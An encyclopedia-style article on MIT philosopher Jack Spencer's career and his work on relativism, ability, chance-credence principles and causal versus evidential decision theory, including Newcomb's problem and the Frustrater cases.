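# Jack Spencer: career and work in metaphysics and decision theory

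## Spencer's career and the problem of rational choice

Jack Spencer is a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on metaphysics and decision theory. Metaphysics is the study of what reality is like at the most general level, including what facts are, what is possible, and what it is for an event to have a certain chance of happening. Decision theory is the study of what it is rational to choose, usually when the chooser does not know how things will turn out. Spencer's early papers are mostly on metaphysics, and many of the papers since 2019 are on decision theory. In those later papers, Spencer argues against causal decision theory, one of the two leading accounts of rational choice, but defends the verdict on Newcomb's problem that has always been the strongest point in the theory's favor.

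### Posts, fields and co-authors

A web page for MIT's philosophy faculty dated 22 November 2019 lists Spencer as an associate professor working in metaphysics, philosophy of mind and philosophy of language. The staff list of MIT's Department of Linguistics and Philosophy also lists him as an associate professor, with a PhD, under the more formal name John Haven Spencer II.

A later faculty list on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, gives Spencer the same rank but omits philosophy of mind from his fields. It adds decision theory, metaethics (the study of what moral and other evaluative claims amount to) and "chance-credence principles", which are rules about how a person's degrees of belief should follow the objective probabilities.

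The publications show the same shift. PhilPeople lists four papers by Spencer from before 2019: two on relativism, one on ability (*Able to Do the Impossible*, 2017) and one on chance. Spencer's first paper on Newcomb's problem came out in 2019, when MIT's page still left decision theory off its list, so the lists seem to lag slightly behind the work. Spencer also continued to publish on the older subjects, with a paper on relative facts in 2022 and one on chance in 2025.

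Spencer wrote the four early papers alone. Of the eleven papers since then, five have a co-author:

- Ian Wells, who wrote *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019) with Spencer, received a doctorate from MIT in September 2017 for a dissertation called *Evidence and Choice*.
- Arif Ahmed edited *Newcomb's Problem*, a book that Spencer reviewed in 2019, as PhilPeople records, and a year later the two published a joint paper in the journal *Mind* on whether options have objective values.
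- Daniel Muñoz, another MIT doctor (June 2019, with a dissertation on rights and on what people owe to themselves), is the co-author, according to the archive PhilArchive, of a 2020 paper on how much authority the objective "ought" has over someone who knows what it requires.
- Rhys Borchert, whom PhilPeople names as co-author of *Newcomb, frustrated* (2024), worked with Spencer on a hybrid of Newcomb's problem and a case that Spencer and Wells had invented.
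- Ben Levinstein is the co-author, on PhilPeople, of *Bigger, Badder Bugs* (2025), which is about chance and belief.

Three of these five papers deal directly with Newcomb's problem or its relatives, as does much of Spencer's solo work since 2019. Readers need to understand the problem to follow almost any of his work in decision theory.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and you keep whatever is inside.

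Yesterday a predictor studied you and forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the opaque box empty if it predicted that you would take both. The forecasts are 99% reliable, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. You know all this, and you know that nobody will touch the boxes before you choose.

| | The opaque box holds $1,000,000 | The opaque box is empty |
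|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

There are two natural ways to think about this table, and each seems conclusive on its own. Someone who takes one box will almost certainly get $1 million, and someone who takes both will almost certainly get $1,000, which looks like an excellent reason to take one box. But the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Roughly, evidential decision theory makes the first line of thought into a general rule, and causal decision theory does the same with the second.

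### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that a rational agent chooses the option whose choice would be the best news about the outcome. To work out how good the news is, take each state the world might be in, find how probable that state is *given that you choose the option*, multiply by the value of the result, and add up:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

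Here A is an option, S ranges over the possible states, P(S | A) is the probability of S conditional on choosing A, and u(A, S) is the value of choosing A when S holds. With values in dollars, the sums are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT favours one box, by a wide margin. The margin does not depend on the predictor being nearly perfect. If the reliability is r, one-boxing has the higher figure whenever 1,000,000r is greater than 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r, that is, whenever r is above 0.5005. A predictor who does very slightly better than a coin toss is enough. (The sums treat every dollar as worth the same, which is unrealistic for amounts like these, but I doubt anyone's taste for money is odd enough to change the verdict at 99%.)

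Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that a rational agent chooses the option with the best expected causal effects. The formula differs from the evidential one in a single place:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

The states K are now ones that your choice cannot affect, and each K settles what every option would bring about. The weight on each state is its plain probability, P(K), with no condition about what you choose. In Newcomb's problem there are two such states, the full box and the empty box. Let p be your degree of belief that the box is full:

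- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out ahead by $1,000, and p drops out of the comparison.

Someone who is sure of taking one box should be 99% confident that the box is full (p = 0.99), so CDT compares $990,000 for one box with $991,000 for both. Someone who is sure of taking both should be only 1% confident (p = 0.01), which makes the figures $10,000 and $11,000. EDT instead compares the $990,000 for one box in the first case with the $11,000 for both in the second. Defenders of CDT will call this comparison illegitimate, because nobody has a choice between a probably full box and a probably empty one. Defenders of EDT will reply that it is the only comparison worth making, since those are the sums a person can actually expect on taking one box or two.

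In this example, CDT favours taking both boxes by the same $1,000, however your confidence changes as you lean one way or the other. Many decision problems lack this stability. In what philosophers call unstable problems, leaning towards an option gives you evidence that another would be better, and CDT's ranking can flip as you deliberate. The abstract on PhilPeople for Spencer's 2023 paper *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?* describes the search for a theory that can handle both the Newcomb problems that trouble EDT and the unstable problems that trouble CDT.

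The usual argument that causation matters here, despite such lopsided evidence, starts from more ordinary cases. Suppose that a gene causes both a strong liking for coffee and a heart disease, and that coffee itself doesn't harm the heart. Drinking coffee is bad news, because coffee drinkers are more likely to have the gene. But giving up coffee wouldn't remove the gene. A person who enjoys coffee and abstains to avoid the bad news loses a pleasure without becoming any healthier. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, and most people find that absurd.

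Defenders of EDT reply that the gene works by producing a liking for coffee, which the person can presumably notice before deciding whether to drink it. Drinking a cup then tells them nothing new about their genes, so EDT no longer gives them a reason not to drink it. This reply has some force in the medical case but much less in Newcomb's problem, where we can stipulate that the choice remains strong evidence about the box even for someone fully aware of their own inclinations. Philosophers keep returning to such an artificial example partly because it separates the evidence a choice provides from its causal effects, which tend to be hard to separate in real cases.

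One-boxers argue from results. If a hundred people take one box, about 99 of them get $1,000,000, and the average is $990,000. If another hundred take both boxes, about 99 get $1,000 and one gets $1,001,000, for an average of $11,000. One-boxers ask why, if two-boxing is rational, the people who do it end up so much poorer.

Two-boxers answer that the groups faced different boxes. Nearly all the one-boxers had a million dollars in front of them, nearly all the two-boxers had an empty box, and no one could change what was there. Each one-boxer would have left with $1,000 more by taking both. On this view, the predictor is rewarding people for having a certain disposition, and a choice is not irrational just because someone decided in advance to reward people who choose otherwise. This explains the gap in wealth, but it is less clear whether it answers the objection, since it assumes that one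 should judge a choice while holding the contents of the boxes fixed, which a convinced evidentialist never accepted.

### The causal dominance argument

The standard argument for two-boxing does not need CDT's formula, or any probabilities. It rests on the causal dominance principle, which is that you should not choose an option if another does better in every state of the world that your choice cannot affect. In premises:

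1. You should not choose an option if another does better in every state of the world that your choice cannot affect.
2. The opaque box either holds $1,000,000 or is empty, and your choice cannot affect which.
3. If the box holds $1,000,000, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one.
4. If the box is empty, taking both boxes again gets you $1,000 more.
5. So you should not take only the opaque box.
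6. Taking one box and taking both are your only options, and at least one of them is rational.
7. So you should take both boxes.

The third and fourth premises are arithmetic. The second is part of the story, though someone could resist it by supposing that the choice affects the past and fills the box, which would make this a different problem. The sixth rules out a dilemma in which every option is irrational. Nearly all the philosophical difficulty is therefore in the first premise.

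The restriction to what your choice cannot affect is essential to any sensible dominance principle. Suppose a student is deciding whether to study the night before an exam. Passing is worth 100 to the student and a free evening is worth 5. Not studying is better if the student is going to pass (105 against 100) and also if the student is going to fail (5 against 0). But it would be silly to skip studying for that reason, because studying affects whether the student passes. If studying raises the probability of passing from 20% to 90%, it has an expected value of 90, while not studying has an expected value of 25.

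The causal dominance principle excludes the student's reasoning by requiring that the choice have no influence on the states. One could also exclude it by requiring that the choice be no *evidence* about the states, so that each state has the same probability whichever option you take. The student's reasoning fails this test too, since passing is more probable given that the student studies. EDT agrees with dominance reasoning whenever this second requirement holds, because the conditional probabilities in its formula are then the same for every option.

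In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box depend evidentially but not causally on your choice, so the first requirement allows the argument and the second blocks it. A one-boxer can therefore accept that dominance reasoning is often sound and still reject the first premise, and restating the payoffs will not settle the disagreement.

However, a thought experiment supports the premise. A friend who wants you to do well stands behind the opaque box and can see its contents through a glass back. Whether the box holds a million dollars or nothing, the friend hopes you will take both boxes. You cannot hear the friend, but you already know what the advice would be, and it seems perverse to ignore advice from a well-wisher who knows everything you know and more. An evidentialist may answer that your choice should rest on your own evidence, which does not include what the friend sees. But you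 know what the better-informed friend would recommend, which makes that answer harder to accept.

If one option has a higher value than another in every state K, it also has a higher probability-weighted total, whatever the probabilities are. So CDT never permits a choice that the causal dominance principle forbids, and a counterexample to the principle would also be a counterexample to CDT. The reverse does not hold, because the principle does not apply when each option does better in some states and worse in others. A theory could respect the principle and still depart from CDT in all of those cases.

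In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the first premise and offer counterexamples to it. They still argue for taking both boxes on other grounds, even though giving up the principle might seem to remove at least the best reason for doing so.

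## Metaphysics: relative facts, ability and chance

Spencer's earliest paper on metaphysics, *Relativity and Degrees of Relationality* (2014), is about what it is for one thing to be relative to another. Few dispute that whether an act is legal depends on the jurisdiction, or that whether a lamp is on the left depends on which way you are facing. But philosophers disagree about whether right and wrong are relative to a culture, or colors to a type of perceiver. Spencer criticizes a style of argument that, if sound, would refute relativism about almost anything, whatever the details.

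### Relativity without hidden relations

Critics of relativism often assume that a relative property is really a relation. "Legal" looks like a property that an act has by itself, but it links an act to a jurisdiction, much as "taller than" links two people. If wrongness is relative to culture, then on this model nothing is just wrong, and there is only the relation of being wrong by some culture's standards. The critic then argues that the property in question is plainly not a relation, and concludes that it isn't relative either. Spencer calls this an arity argument. (Arity is the number of things that a property or relation applies to at once: one for "round", two for "taller than".)

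The metaphysician David Lewis asked how you can be bent when you sit and straight when you stand if you are wholly present at both times. He concluded that you are made of temporal parts, one of them bent and another straight. Another obvious answer is that shape is relative to time. Lewis took this to mean that shapes are relations between things and times, and he thought that anyone who knows what shape is knows that shapes are not relations.

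Lewis's opponents replied that being bent could remain an ordinary one-place property if *having* the property were relative to a time. For example, you might have-at-noon the property of being bent. Lewis granted that this keeps shapes as one-place properties, but objected that nothing would then simply be bent.

Spencer answers both arguments by comparing times with possible worlds. Mars is spherical but could have been a pyramid. It is natural to think of being spherical as a single one-place property that different things have in different worlds. Spencer thinks that different things can likewise have the same property at different times or for different types of perceiver. He calls this view variabilism and contrasts it with relationalism, which treats the property as a relation to a time or perceiver. If variabilism is true of both being bent and having a property, neither involves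 a hidden relation to a time, so you simply are bent at noon and simply aren't at one o'clock.

Spencer argues that relationalism and variabilism are distinct views. Both sides can accept the relations, but the variabilist also believes in a further property. Intuitions about real change offer a way to test whether that property exists. Suppose the mice around Remy, a big mouse, are gradually replaced with larger animals. Remy was big for the company and is now small for it, but hasn't changed, so relationalism looks right about size. Someone who stands up, however, really does change shape, so variabilism looks right about shape. A skeptic could dismiss these intuitions, but would then have to explain why they divide the cases so neatly.

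The view also applies to color. Suppose a color chip looks plum to John and aqua to Jane, and neither is misperceiving it. If colors were relations to perceivers, the chip would have several fully specific colors at once, but we ordinarily think that something plum all over can't also be aqua all over. On the variabilist view, the chip has exactly one fully specific color, but which one differs between John's type of perceiver and Jane's.

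The drawback is that there may be no neutral standpoint from which to list all the facts. Spencer accepts this, and says that applying variabilism twice gives the most radical form of relativism. Some readers will find it too radical to believe. But arity arguments were supposed to show that relativism is incoherent, so Spencer needs only a coherent alternative to block them.

### Disagreement and reversibility

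*Disagreement and Attitudinal Relativism* (2016) discusses a problem about language. Suppose someone has tossed a coin and covered it. You say, "It might be heads." A friend who has peeked says, "No, it can't be." You seem to disagree, and invariantists explain this by holding that "it might be heads" expresses the same proposition whoever says it, and that you accept this proposition while your friend rejects it.

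Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder object that such sentences are reversible. Before the coin is uncovered, you accept "it might be heads and it might be tails". You aren't making a mistake, yet you are certain that you will reject this sentence in a minute, when you have more information. If the sentence expresses one proposition throughout, you are accepting something that you know you will reject once you are better informed, which would normally be irrational.

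Spencer keeps the constant proposition, which an invariantist needs to explain the disagreement. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he develops a non-standard theory of propositional attitudes such as belief, called attitudinal relativism, and uses it to give an invariantist account of disagreement that allows for reversibility. So he revises the account of what it is to believe a proposition. That is a substantial change to make to account for words like "might", but Ross and Schroeder's argument suggests that an invariantist has to change something.

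### Relative facts in an absolute world

*Relativity in a Fundamentally Absolute World* (2022) returns to metaphysics with a different worry. If the world is physical at bottom, and the physical facts are the same for everyone, how could anything relative arise from them? Spencer defends three claims:

- All fundamental facts are absolute.
- Some facts do not supervene on the fundamental facts, meaning that they could have been different even if the fundamental facts had been exactly the same.
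- Only relative facts fail to supervene in this way.

Spencer reaches the second, more surprising claim through an argument against relativism. Suppose that Mars looks red to Ralf, a human, and green to Alf, an alien, and that "Mars is red" is true for Ralf and false for Alf. Suppose also that the fundamental facts entail that Mars is red, so that it is a necessary truth that if the fundamental facts hold, Mars is red. If necessary truths and fundamental facts are true for everyone, then "Mars is red" is true for Alf too, which contradicts the first supposition. A relativist therefore has to give up one of three claims: that fundamental facts are true for everyone, that necessary truths are true for everyone, or that the fundamental facts entail all the others.

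Spencer gives up the last. In his view, metaphysical laws lead from the fundamental facts to the rest, and some of these laws hold only for certain individuals. The law that things with Mars's physical make-up are red holds for those to whom such things look red, while a different law holds for Alf. This doesn't make colors depend on us in an objectionable way, because the law that holds for Ralf still makes Mars red in a world without human beings.

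On this view, two worlds could match in every physical detail while Mars is red in one and green in the other. Many philosophers would define physicalism in a way that rules this out. Spencer defines it as the claim that the physical facts entail all the *fundamental* facts, which leaves room for relative colors. To support this definition, he imagines a god who creates the world by fixing the physical facts, including how Mars looks to Ralf and to Alf, and then has nothing left to create. Still, someone who became a physicalist because they thought physics would settle everything may feel that this definition loses what made physicalism appealing.

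### Able to do the impossible

The poss-ability principle is that an agent is able to do something only if it is metaphysically possible for the agent to do it. It is metaphysically possible for you to run a mile in a minute, since the laws of nature could have been different, but not to find an even prime number greater than two. So the principle rules out very little, and philosophers mostly took it for granted before Spencer argued against it in *Able to Do the Impossible* (2017).

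His simplest counterexample concerns a student called G who lives in a deterministic world, one where the initial conditions and the laws of nature fix everything that ever happens. Let h be a complete statement of the initial conditions, l a complete statement of the laws, and h ∧ l the two together. In G's community, h ∧ l is fairly common knowledge, and schools teach it. G is one of the brightest students in the class but was at home with flu on the day the teacher covered it. She never comes across it again, and never believes it. The argument then runs as follows:

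1. Since the world is deterministic, h ∧ l entails every fact about its history, including the fact that G never believes h ∧ l.
2. Consider any possible world in which G does believe h ∧ l. By step 1, h ∧ l is false there. Nobody can know a falsehood, so G doesn't know it.
3. Consider any possible world in which G does not believe h ∧ l. Knowing something requires believing it, so G doesn't know it there either.
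4. These are all the possible worlds, so it is metaphysically impossible for G to know h ∧ l.
5. But G is able to know h ∧ l.
6. So G is able to do something that it is metaphysically impossible for her to do.

The first four steps are hard to fault. Spencer supports the fifth by comparing G with the other students. He argues that she is able to know h ∧ l "no less than her fellow classmates", since she is as clever as they are and only needed to turn up.

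More ordinary abilities, such as the ability to stand, don't have this feature. If you are sitting in a deterministic world, there are still possible worlds, with a slightly different past or slightly different laws, in which you stand. There are also worlds in which G goes to class that day, but h ∧ l is false in all of them because it describes a history in which she stays at home. Changing the world enough to let G learn the proposition also makes the proposition false. Spencer therefore thinks that an ability guarantees at least one possible success only when there are enough representative attempts across the possible worlds, and there aren't enough in G's case.

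If the principle is false, so are the leading theories of ability. One family, which includes G. E. Moore's, explains what you can do in terms of what you would do if you chose or tried. Another, which Spencer regards as the prevailing view, explains it in terms of what you do in some suitable range of possible worlds. Both imply that you can do something only if there is a possible world in which you do it. Spencer also points out that the principle is a premise in some of the main arguments for incompatibilism, the view that nobody in a deterministic world could have acted otherwise. Without it, those arguments fail as they stand. However, G's case will not persuade an incompatibilist, who already denies that G could have done anything but stay at home and remain ignorant.

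The most developed reply is by Nguyen, in *Unable to Do the Impossible*, which appeared in *Mind* in 2020. Nguyen assumes for the sake of argument that determinism leaves ordinary abilities intact, and still denies step 5. Part of the case is a list of other plausible principles that would have to go along with the poss-ability principle:

- If you would fail to do something no matter what you tried, you can't do it.
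- If it is necessary that you do one thing exactly when you do another, and you can do the first, you can do the second. G knows h ∧ l in no possible world, and proves that 2 is odd in no possible world, so this principle would let her prove that 2 is odd if she could know h ∧ l.
- If a proposition entails that you don't know it, you can't know it.

Nguyen counts these as further reasons not to side with Spencer. But the first two fail almost automatically once someone can do the impossible, so they add less to the case against him than they seem to. The third is more independent. Even so, Spencer has a variant in which G knows h ∧ l but never teaches it to anyone. In this variant, nobody has to know something that rules out their own knowledge, although Nguyen answers that a parallel principle about teaching is just as plausible.

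Nguyen is more persuasive in explaining why step 5 seems true. "G can know the initial conditions and the laws" has two readings. On one, G could have been in a position to know whatever the initial conditions and laws then were, which is true. On the other, G could have known the particular proposition h ∧ l, which is what Spencer needs. The difference is easy to miss here but obvious in other cases. Jones can become the tallest man alive, and Sultan Kösen is the tallest man alive, but Jones can't become Sultan Kösen. If G had gone to class, the laws (or the initial conditions) would have been very slightly different, and she would have learned those instead.

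Nguyen responds to the comparison with the other students by arguing that similar people in similar situations can differ in what they can do. Ann and her exact duplicate Alice can both write an autobiography, but only Alice can write one without giving an account of Ann's life. It would be a contradiction for Ann to do so, just as it would be for G to know h ∧ l, since h ∧ l entails that she doesn't know it. A defender of Spencer might say that Ann's inability is a quirk of how we describe the task, while G lacks knowledge that her friends actually have. That difference seems real. But once the two readings are separated, it is much less clear that anyone had a firm intuition about the one Spencer needs, so Nguyen probably has the stronger argument about G.

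One objection from other critics concerns propositions like "it is raining and G does not know that it is raining", which can be true although G could never know them. Philosophers call these Fitch propositions, and h ∧ l resembles them. Spencer answers that if people are unable to know Fitch propositions, then someone can be able to know each of two things without being able to know both together. *The Poss-Ability Principle, G-cases, and Fitch Propositions* improves the objection to avoid this reply. Hausmann (2026), in *It Is Impossible to Be Able to Do the Impossible*, sets the cases aside and argues against the thesis itself, on the grounds that anyone able to do the impossible could do something with incredible consequences and would have inconsistent obligations.

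### Crystal balls and the Present Principle

Chance is the objective probability of an event, and credence is a person's degree of belief that it will happen. The two should presumably be connected, since it would be strange to be 80% confident that a coin will land heads if you know the chance is 50%. According to Spencer's Present Principle, your credence in an event should equal your expectation of its present chance. If you are 50% confident that a coin is fair and 50% confident that it has a 90% chance of landing heads, your credence in heads should be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7.

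The Present Principle would fail if there were crystal balls. In *No Crystal Balls*, Spencer (2018) takes the term from the philosopher Ned Hall and applies it to anything in the present that carries information about a part of the future that is still undetermined, such as an arrangement of magical tea leaves or the memories of a time traveler. Suppose a fair coin will be tossed tomorrow, its present chance of landing heads is 50%, and a time traveler with an excellent record remembers that it landed heads. Your evidence then supports being much more confident of heads than the 50% that the Present Principle requires.

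Lewis's better-known rule, the Principal Principle, avoids the trouble with an exception: you should match your credence to the chance unless you have "inadmissible" information, of which news from the future is the standard example. Spencer would rather keep the simpler rule, and argues that crystal balls are metaphysically impossible. (The predictor in Newcomb's problem needn't be one, since it could work from facts about you that are already settled.)

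This is a bold claim about time travelers, whom many philosophers consider possible. The natural argument for it is that if the present state of the world indicates that the coin will land heads, the present chance of heads can't still be 50%. Those who think crystal balls are possible will answer that the chance depends on the forces acting on the coin, which don't include a time traveler's memories. So the dispute is partly about what chance is, which is also the question behind Spencer's later paper on the subject.

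### Humean Supervenience and the principles of trust

Loewer (1996), in *Humean Supervenience*, quotes Lewis's description of the world as "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact". Humean Supervenience is the thesis that this mosaic fixes everything else, including the laws of nature and the chances, so two worlds with the same mosaic must have the same chances. The thesis is attractive because it makes chances less mysterious by treating them as part of the best summary of what actually happens.

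Levinstein and Spencer (2024), in *Bigger, Badder Bugs*, ask whether chances of this kind could guide belief as they should. They consider the credences that a rational person would have before receiving any evidence, which lets them drop the exception for inadmissible information. With Cr for credence and Ch for chance, the Principal Principle becomes:

Cr(p | Ch(p) = x) = x

In words, on the supposition that the chance of p is x, your credence in p should be x. Lewis saw that this conflicts with his Humean view, and called the problem the "big, bad bug". A world with only two coin flips illustrates it. Suppose that the chance of heads is the proportion of heads in the world's history. If there is one head and one tail, each flip has a 1/2 chance of heads, so the chance of two heads is 1/4. But if both flips had landed heads, the chance of heads would have been 1. On the supposition that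 the chance of two heads is 1/4, you can therefore be certain that there weren't two heads, so your credence in two heads should be 0, but the Principal Principle requires it to be 1/4.

Many Humeans have retreated to the New Principle:

Cr(p | Ch(p) = x) = Ch(p | Ch(p) = x)

Under the New Principle, you match your credence in p to the chance of p on the same supposition. In the example, both are 0, so the conflict disappears. But Levinstein and Spencer argue that the New Principle is too weak, because it allows a low chance to count in favor of a possibility. If there are two possible worlds, each of which gives itself a chance of 0.1 and the other a chance of 0.9, someone who begins with a credence of 1/2 in each satisfies the New Principle. Yet on learning that the first world has a low chance, they should conclude that they are in it, so if they hoped to be in the first world, they should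 hope that its chance is low.

So they propose three principles of trust, which are stronger than the New Principle and weaker than the Principal Principle:

- **Simple Trust:** Cr(p | Ch(p) ≥ x) ≥ x. If you learn that the chance of p is at least x, your credence in p should be at least x.
- **Resilient Trust:** Cr(p | q and Ch(p | q) ≥ x) ≥ x. The same holds when you and the chances both take account of some further information q.
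- **Total Trust:** the same holds for estimates of any quantity. If you learn that the chances give it an expected value of at least x, your own estimate should be at least x.

You can trust a forecaster without agreeing with them. If you think a forecaster is too timid, you might expect a company to make $2 million whenever they predict $1 million. On hearing that the forecast is at least $1 million, you still expect at least $1 million. Total Trust matters most for decisions because it holds exactly when it is always rational to let the chances determine your choice, so that you take whichever option has the highest expected value according to them.

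The conflict with Humean Supervenience arises in a world that consists of six coin flips. Suppose, as the Humean says, that each sequence of heads and tails fixes the chances. Suppose also that for every possible proportion of heads, there is some sequence at which each flip independently has exactly that chance of heads. In the natural case, the chance of heads is 2/6 only where two flips land heads, 3/6 only where three do, and so on. Let p be the proposition that one of two particular sequences occurs, either a two-heads sequence where the chance is 2/6 or a four-heads sequence where it is 4/6.

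At either of the two sequences in p, the chance of p is 20/729, or about 0.027. At a three-heads sequence, where the chance of heads is 1/2, all 64 sequences are equally likely, so the chance of p is higher, at 2/64, or about 0.031. Suppose you learn that the chance of p is at least 2/64. This rules out both sequences in p, so your credence in p should be 0, but according to Simple Trust it should be at least 2/64.

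The Humean does no better if the chances don't correspond to the numbers of heads in this natural way. Some sequence will then have a higher chance according to another sequence than according to itself, and anyone who learns that it has this higher chance can rule it out.

A Humean could deny that there is a suitable sequence for every proportion of heads. Levinstein and Spencer reply that limiting how close chances can come to frequencies is much odder than limiting how far they can stray, since scientists often arrive at chances by fitting a curve to the frequencies. They also prove a second result, for Total Trust, from weaker but more technical assumptions. In large enough models that satisfy them, Total Trust implies that every coin whose flips are independent and have the same chance of heads is fair, except perhaps where all the flips land the same way. In a world where a quarter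 of the flips land heads and there is no other pattern, the coin could not have a 1/4 chance of heads, which is hard to reconcile with science.

Both proofs concern finite strings of coin flips of a fixed length, which are not much like our world. In Levinstein and Spencer's experience, the problem seems to get worse in larger and more complex models, but they haven't proved this, and they invite Humeans to find a model in which some strong enough principle survives. They also leave open whether trust is enough. The Present Principle requires your credence to equal your expectation of the present chance, and anyone who still accepts it will want more than Total Trust, which has no such requirement.

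### Caring about vague matters

*Intrinsically Desiring the Vague* (2022) is about whether it can be rational to want something vague for its own sake. Some matters seem vague, such as whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Andrew Bacon, whose 2018 defense of vague propositions Spencer considers the most comprehensive, holds that it is not rational to care about them intrinsically. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Spencer partly agrees. It may be rational to care intrinsically about pain only if it is precise, but Spencer thinks a person can rationally care about truth for its own sake even if it is vague.

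## Two-boxing and objective value: the work with Wells and Ahmed

Spencer was working on decision theory earlier than the publication dates suggest. *Why Take Both Boxes?*, his paper with Ian Wells, is in a 2019 volume but first came out in October 2017. Spencer and Wells thank a 2015 reading group at Rutgers University, so they had probably shown people a version by then. They also thank Arif Ahmed, whose suggestion on behalf of one-boxers they discuss near the end. In December 2019, Ahmed and Spencer published a paper on the idea behind that discussion, that options have objective values.

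### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells argue against CDT before they turn to the causal dominance principle. One of their two counterexamples to CDT is the Frustrater.

An envelope holds $40, and two opaque boxes, A and B, hold $100 between them. You may take any one of the three. Yesterday the Frustrater, a reliable predictor who wants people to choose badly, divided the $100 according to a prediction about you:

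| | It predicted box A | It predicted box B | It predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Suppose the predictions are 90% reliable. If you take box A, there is a 90% chance that it is empty. Even if it contains the full $100 whenever the prediction is mistaken, taking A is worth only 0.1 × $100 = $10 on EDT, and the same goes for B. So EDT recommends the envelope.

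CDT values each box at the amount you expect it to hold, without treating your choice as evidence. The two values always add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the $40 envelope. Which box it recommends depends on what you expect to do. If you expect to take A, you should think the money is in B, but as you become more confident that you will take B, A starts to look better.

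Spencer and Wells say that rationality requires taking the envelope. They rule out tossing a coin between the boxes by supposing that the Frustrater can detect this and punishes it severely. They also consider splitting the decision in two, so that you first decide whether to give up the envelope and then choose a box. Under CDT, you should then keep the envelope, because you can foresee that you would probably pick the empty box. They answer that this is a different decision problem, and that CDT still gives the wrong answer in the original one.

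A similar choice could arise in ordinary life. A commuter might have to choose between two highways and a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which highway is faster varies from day to day. If commuters think alike, the highway this commuter picks will probably be the crowded one, so taking the ferry seems sensible.

In *Risk-averse Causalists Aren't So Easily Frustrated*, Solomon argues that our preference for the envelope comes from risk-aversion. If you are 50% confident that the $100 is in a given box, taking that box is worth $50 on average, but many people would prefer a guaranteed $40. Risk-aversion was a problem for theories of expected value before CDT existed, so defenders of CDT already need a response to it. They can adopt a version of CDT that allows for risk-aversion, or call it irrational and dismiss the intuition about the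 envelope too.

James Joyce offers a second defense of CDT, holding that it gives the right advice once a person's beliefs and inclinations have settled into equilibrium. Spencer replies in the 2019 review of Ahmed's collection, *Newcomb's Problem*, with a slightly altered Frustrater. If the predictor expects you to take the envelope, it now tosses a fair coin to decide which box gets the whole $100. In Joyce's equilibrium, you think each box has a 50% chance of holding the $100, so the envelope is the only irrational choice by CDT's standard. Yet people who take the envelope always get $40, and people who take a box almost always get nothing.

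One-boxers also point to their better results, and two-boxers answer that one-boxers did better only because they had better opportunities. That answer does not work here, because the coin toss ensures that everyone faces a full box, an empty box and an envelope.

Ahmed's essay in the collection defends the one-boxers by arguing that two people have the same opportunities if their choices are evidence for the same possible results, even if one of them has a million dollars waiting and the other doesn't. Spencer objects that we could then improve people's opportunities just by deluding them, for example by convincing poor people that hard work will make them rich when it won't. This objection seems fair, and it lets Spencer use an argument from results against CDT without accepting such an argument for one-boxing.

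### Counterexamples to causal dominance

The Frustrater is not a counterexample to the causal dominance principle. Either box might be empty, so neither beats the envelope in every state. To refute the principle, Spencer and Wells need a case where some other option does better than the rational one in every state.

In their first such case, a firefighter on the way to a burning building calculates the expected causal value of entering by each of three doors and writes the results on a card, but on arrival the card is gone. The firefighter remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the left and right doors scored 0 and 10 in some order, but not which was which. Recalculating would take so long that everyone inside would die. The right door scored 10 and would save more people than either of the others however the residents are distributed, but the firefighter hasn't had time to notice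 this. Spencer and Wells say that the firefighter should take the middle door, even though it is causally dominated.

Some philosophers hold that decision theory is only about ideal agents, who know their own minds perfectly and see every logical consequence of what they believe. Spencer and Wells disagree, but they also offer a case aimed at these philosophers, the Semi-Frustrater. You press a white or a black button and get what is in the box of that color. One box holds $100 and the other is empty, and as before, the predictor tries to put the money in the box you won't choose. You may press with either hand, and you get an extra $5 for using your right. But the predictor scanned only half your brain, and is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and only 50% reliable about left-handed ones.

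| | White box holds $100 | Black box holds $100 |
|---|---|---|
| White button, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| White button, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black button, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| Black button, left hand | $0 | $100 |

Whichever button you press and whatever the boxes hold, pressing with your right hand gets you $5 more than pressing with your left, so the principle rules out using your left hand. But if you press right-handed, you can expect only 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $105 = $15, while a left-handed press gives you an even chance of $100, or an expected $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that you should use your left hand and that either button will do.

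Solomon's explanation of the Frustrater doesn't easily apply to this case. The left hand offers no safe sum, and a cautious person who ignores the evidence from their own choice has no reason to accept $5 less in every state.

A two-boxer might object that the Semi-Frustrater is just Newcomb's problem again, with left-handers in the role of one-boxers. Spencer and Wells answer that one-boxers end up richer because they choose in rooms that contain more money. Left-handers and right-handers all choose in rooms where the same $105 is available, so the rooms can't explain why left-handers do better. Still, a right-hander who finds the white box empty can truthfully say that pressing the same button with the left hand would have been $5 worse. Anyone who finds that thought decisive in Newcomb's problem still needs a reason not to find it decisive here.

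### When a quantity can guide a choice

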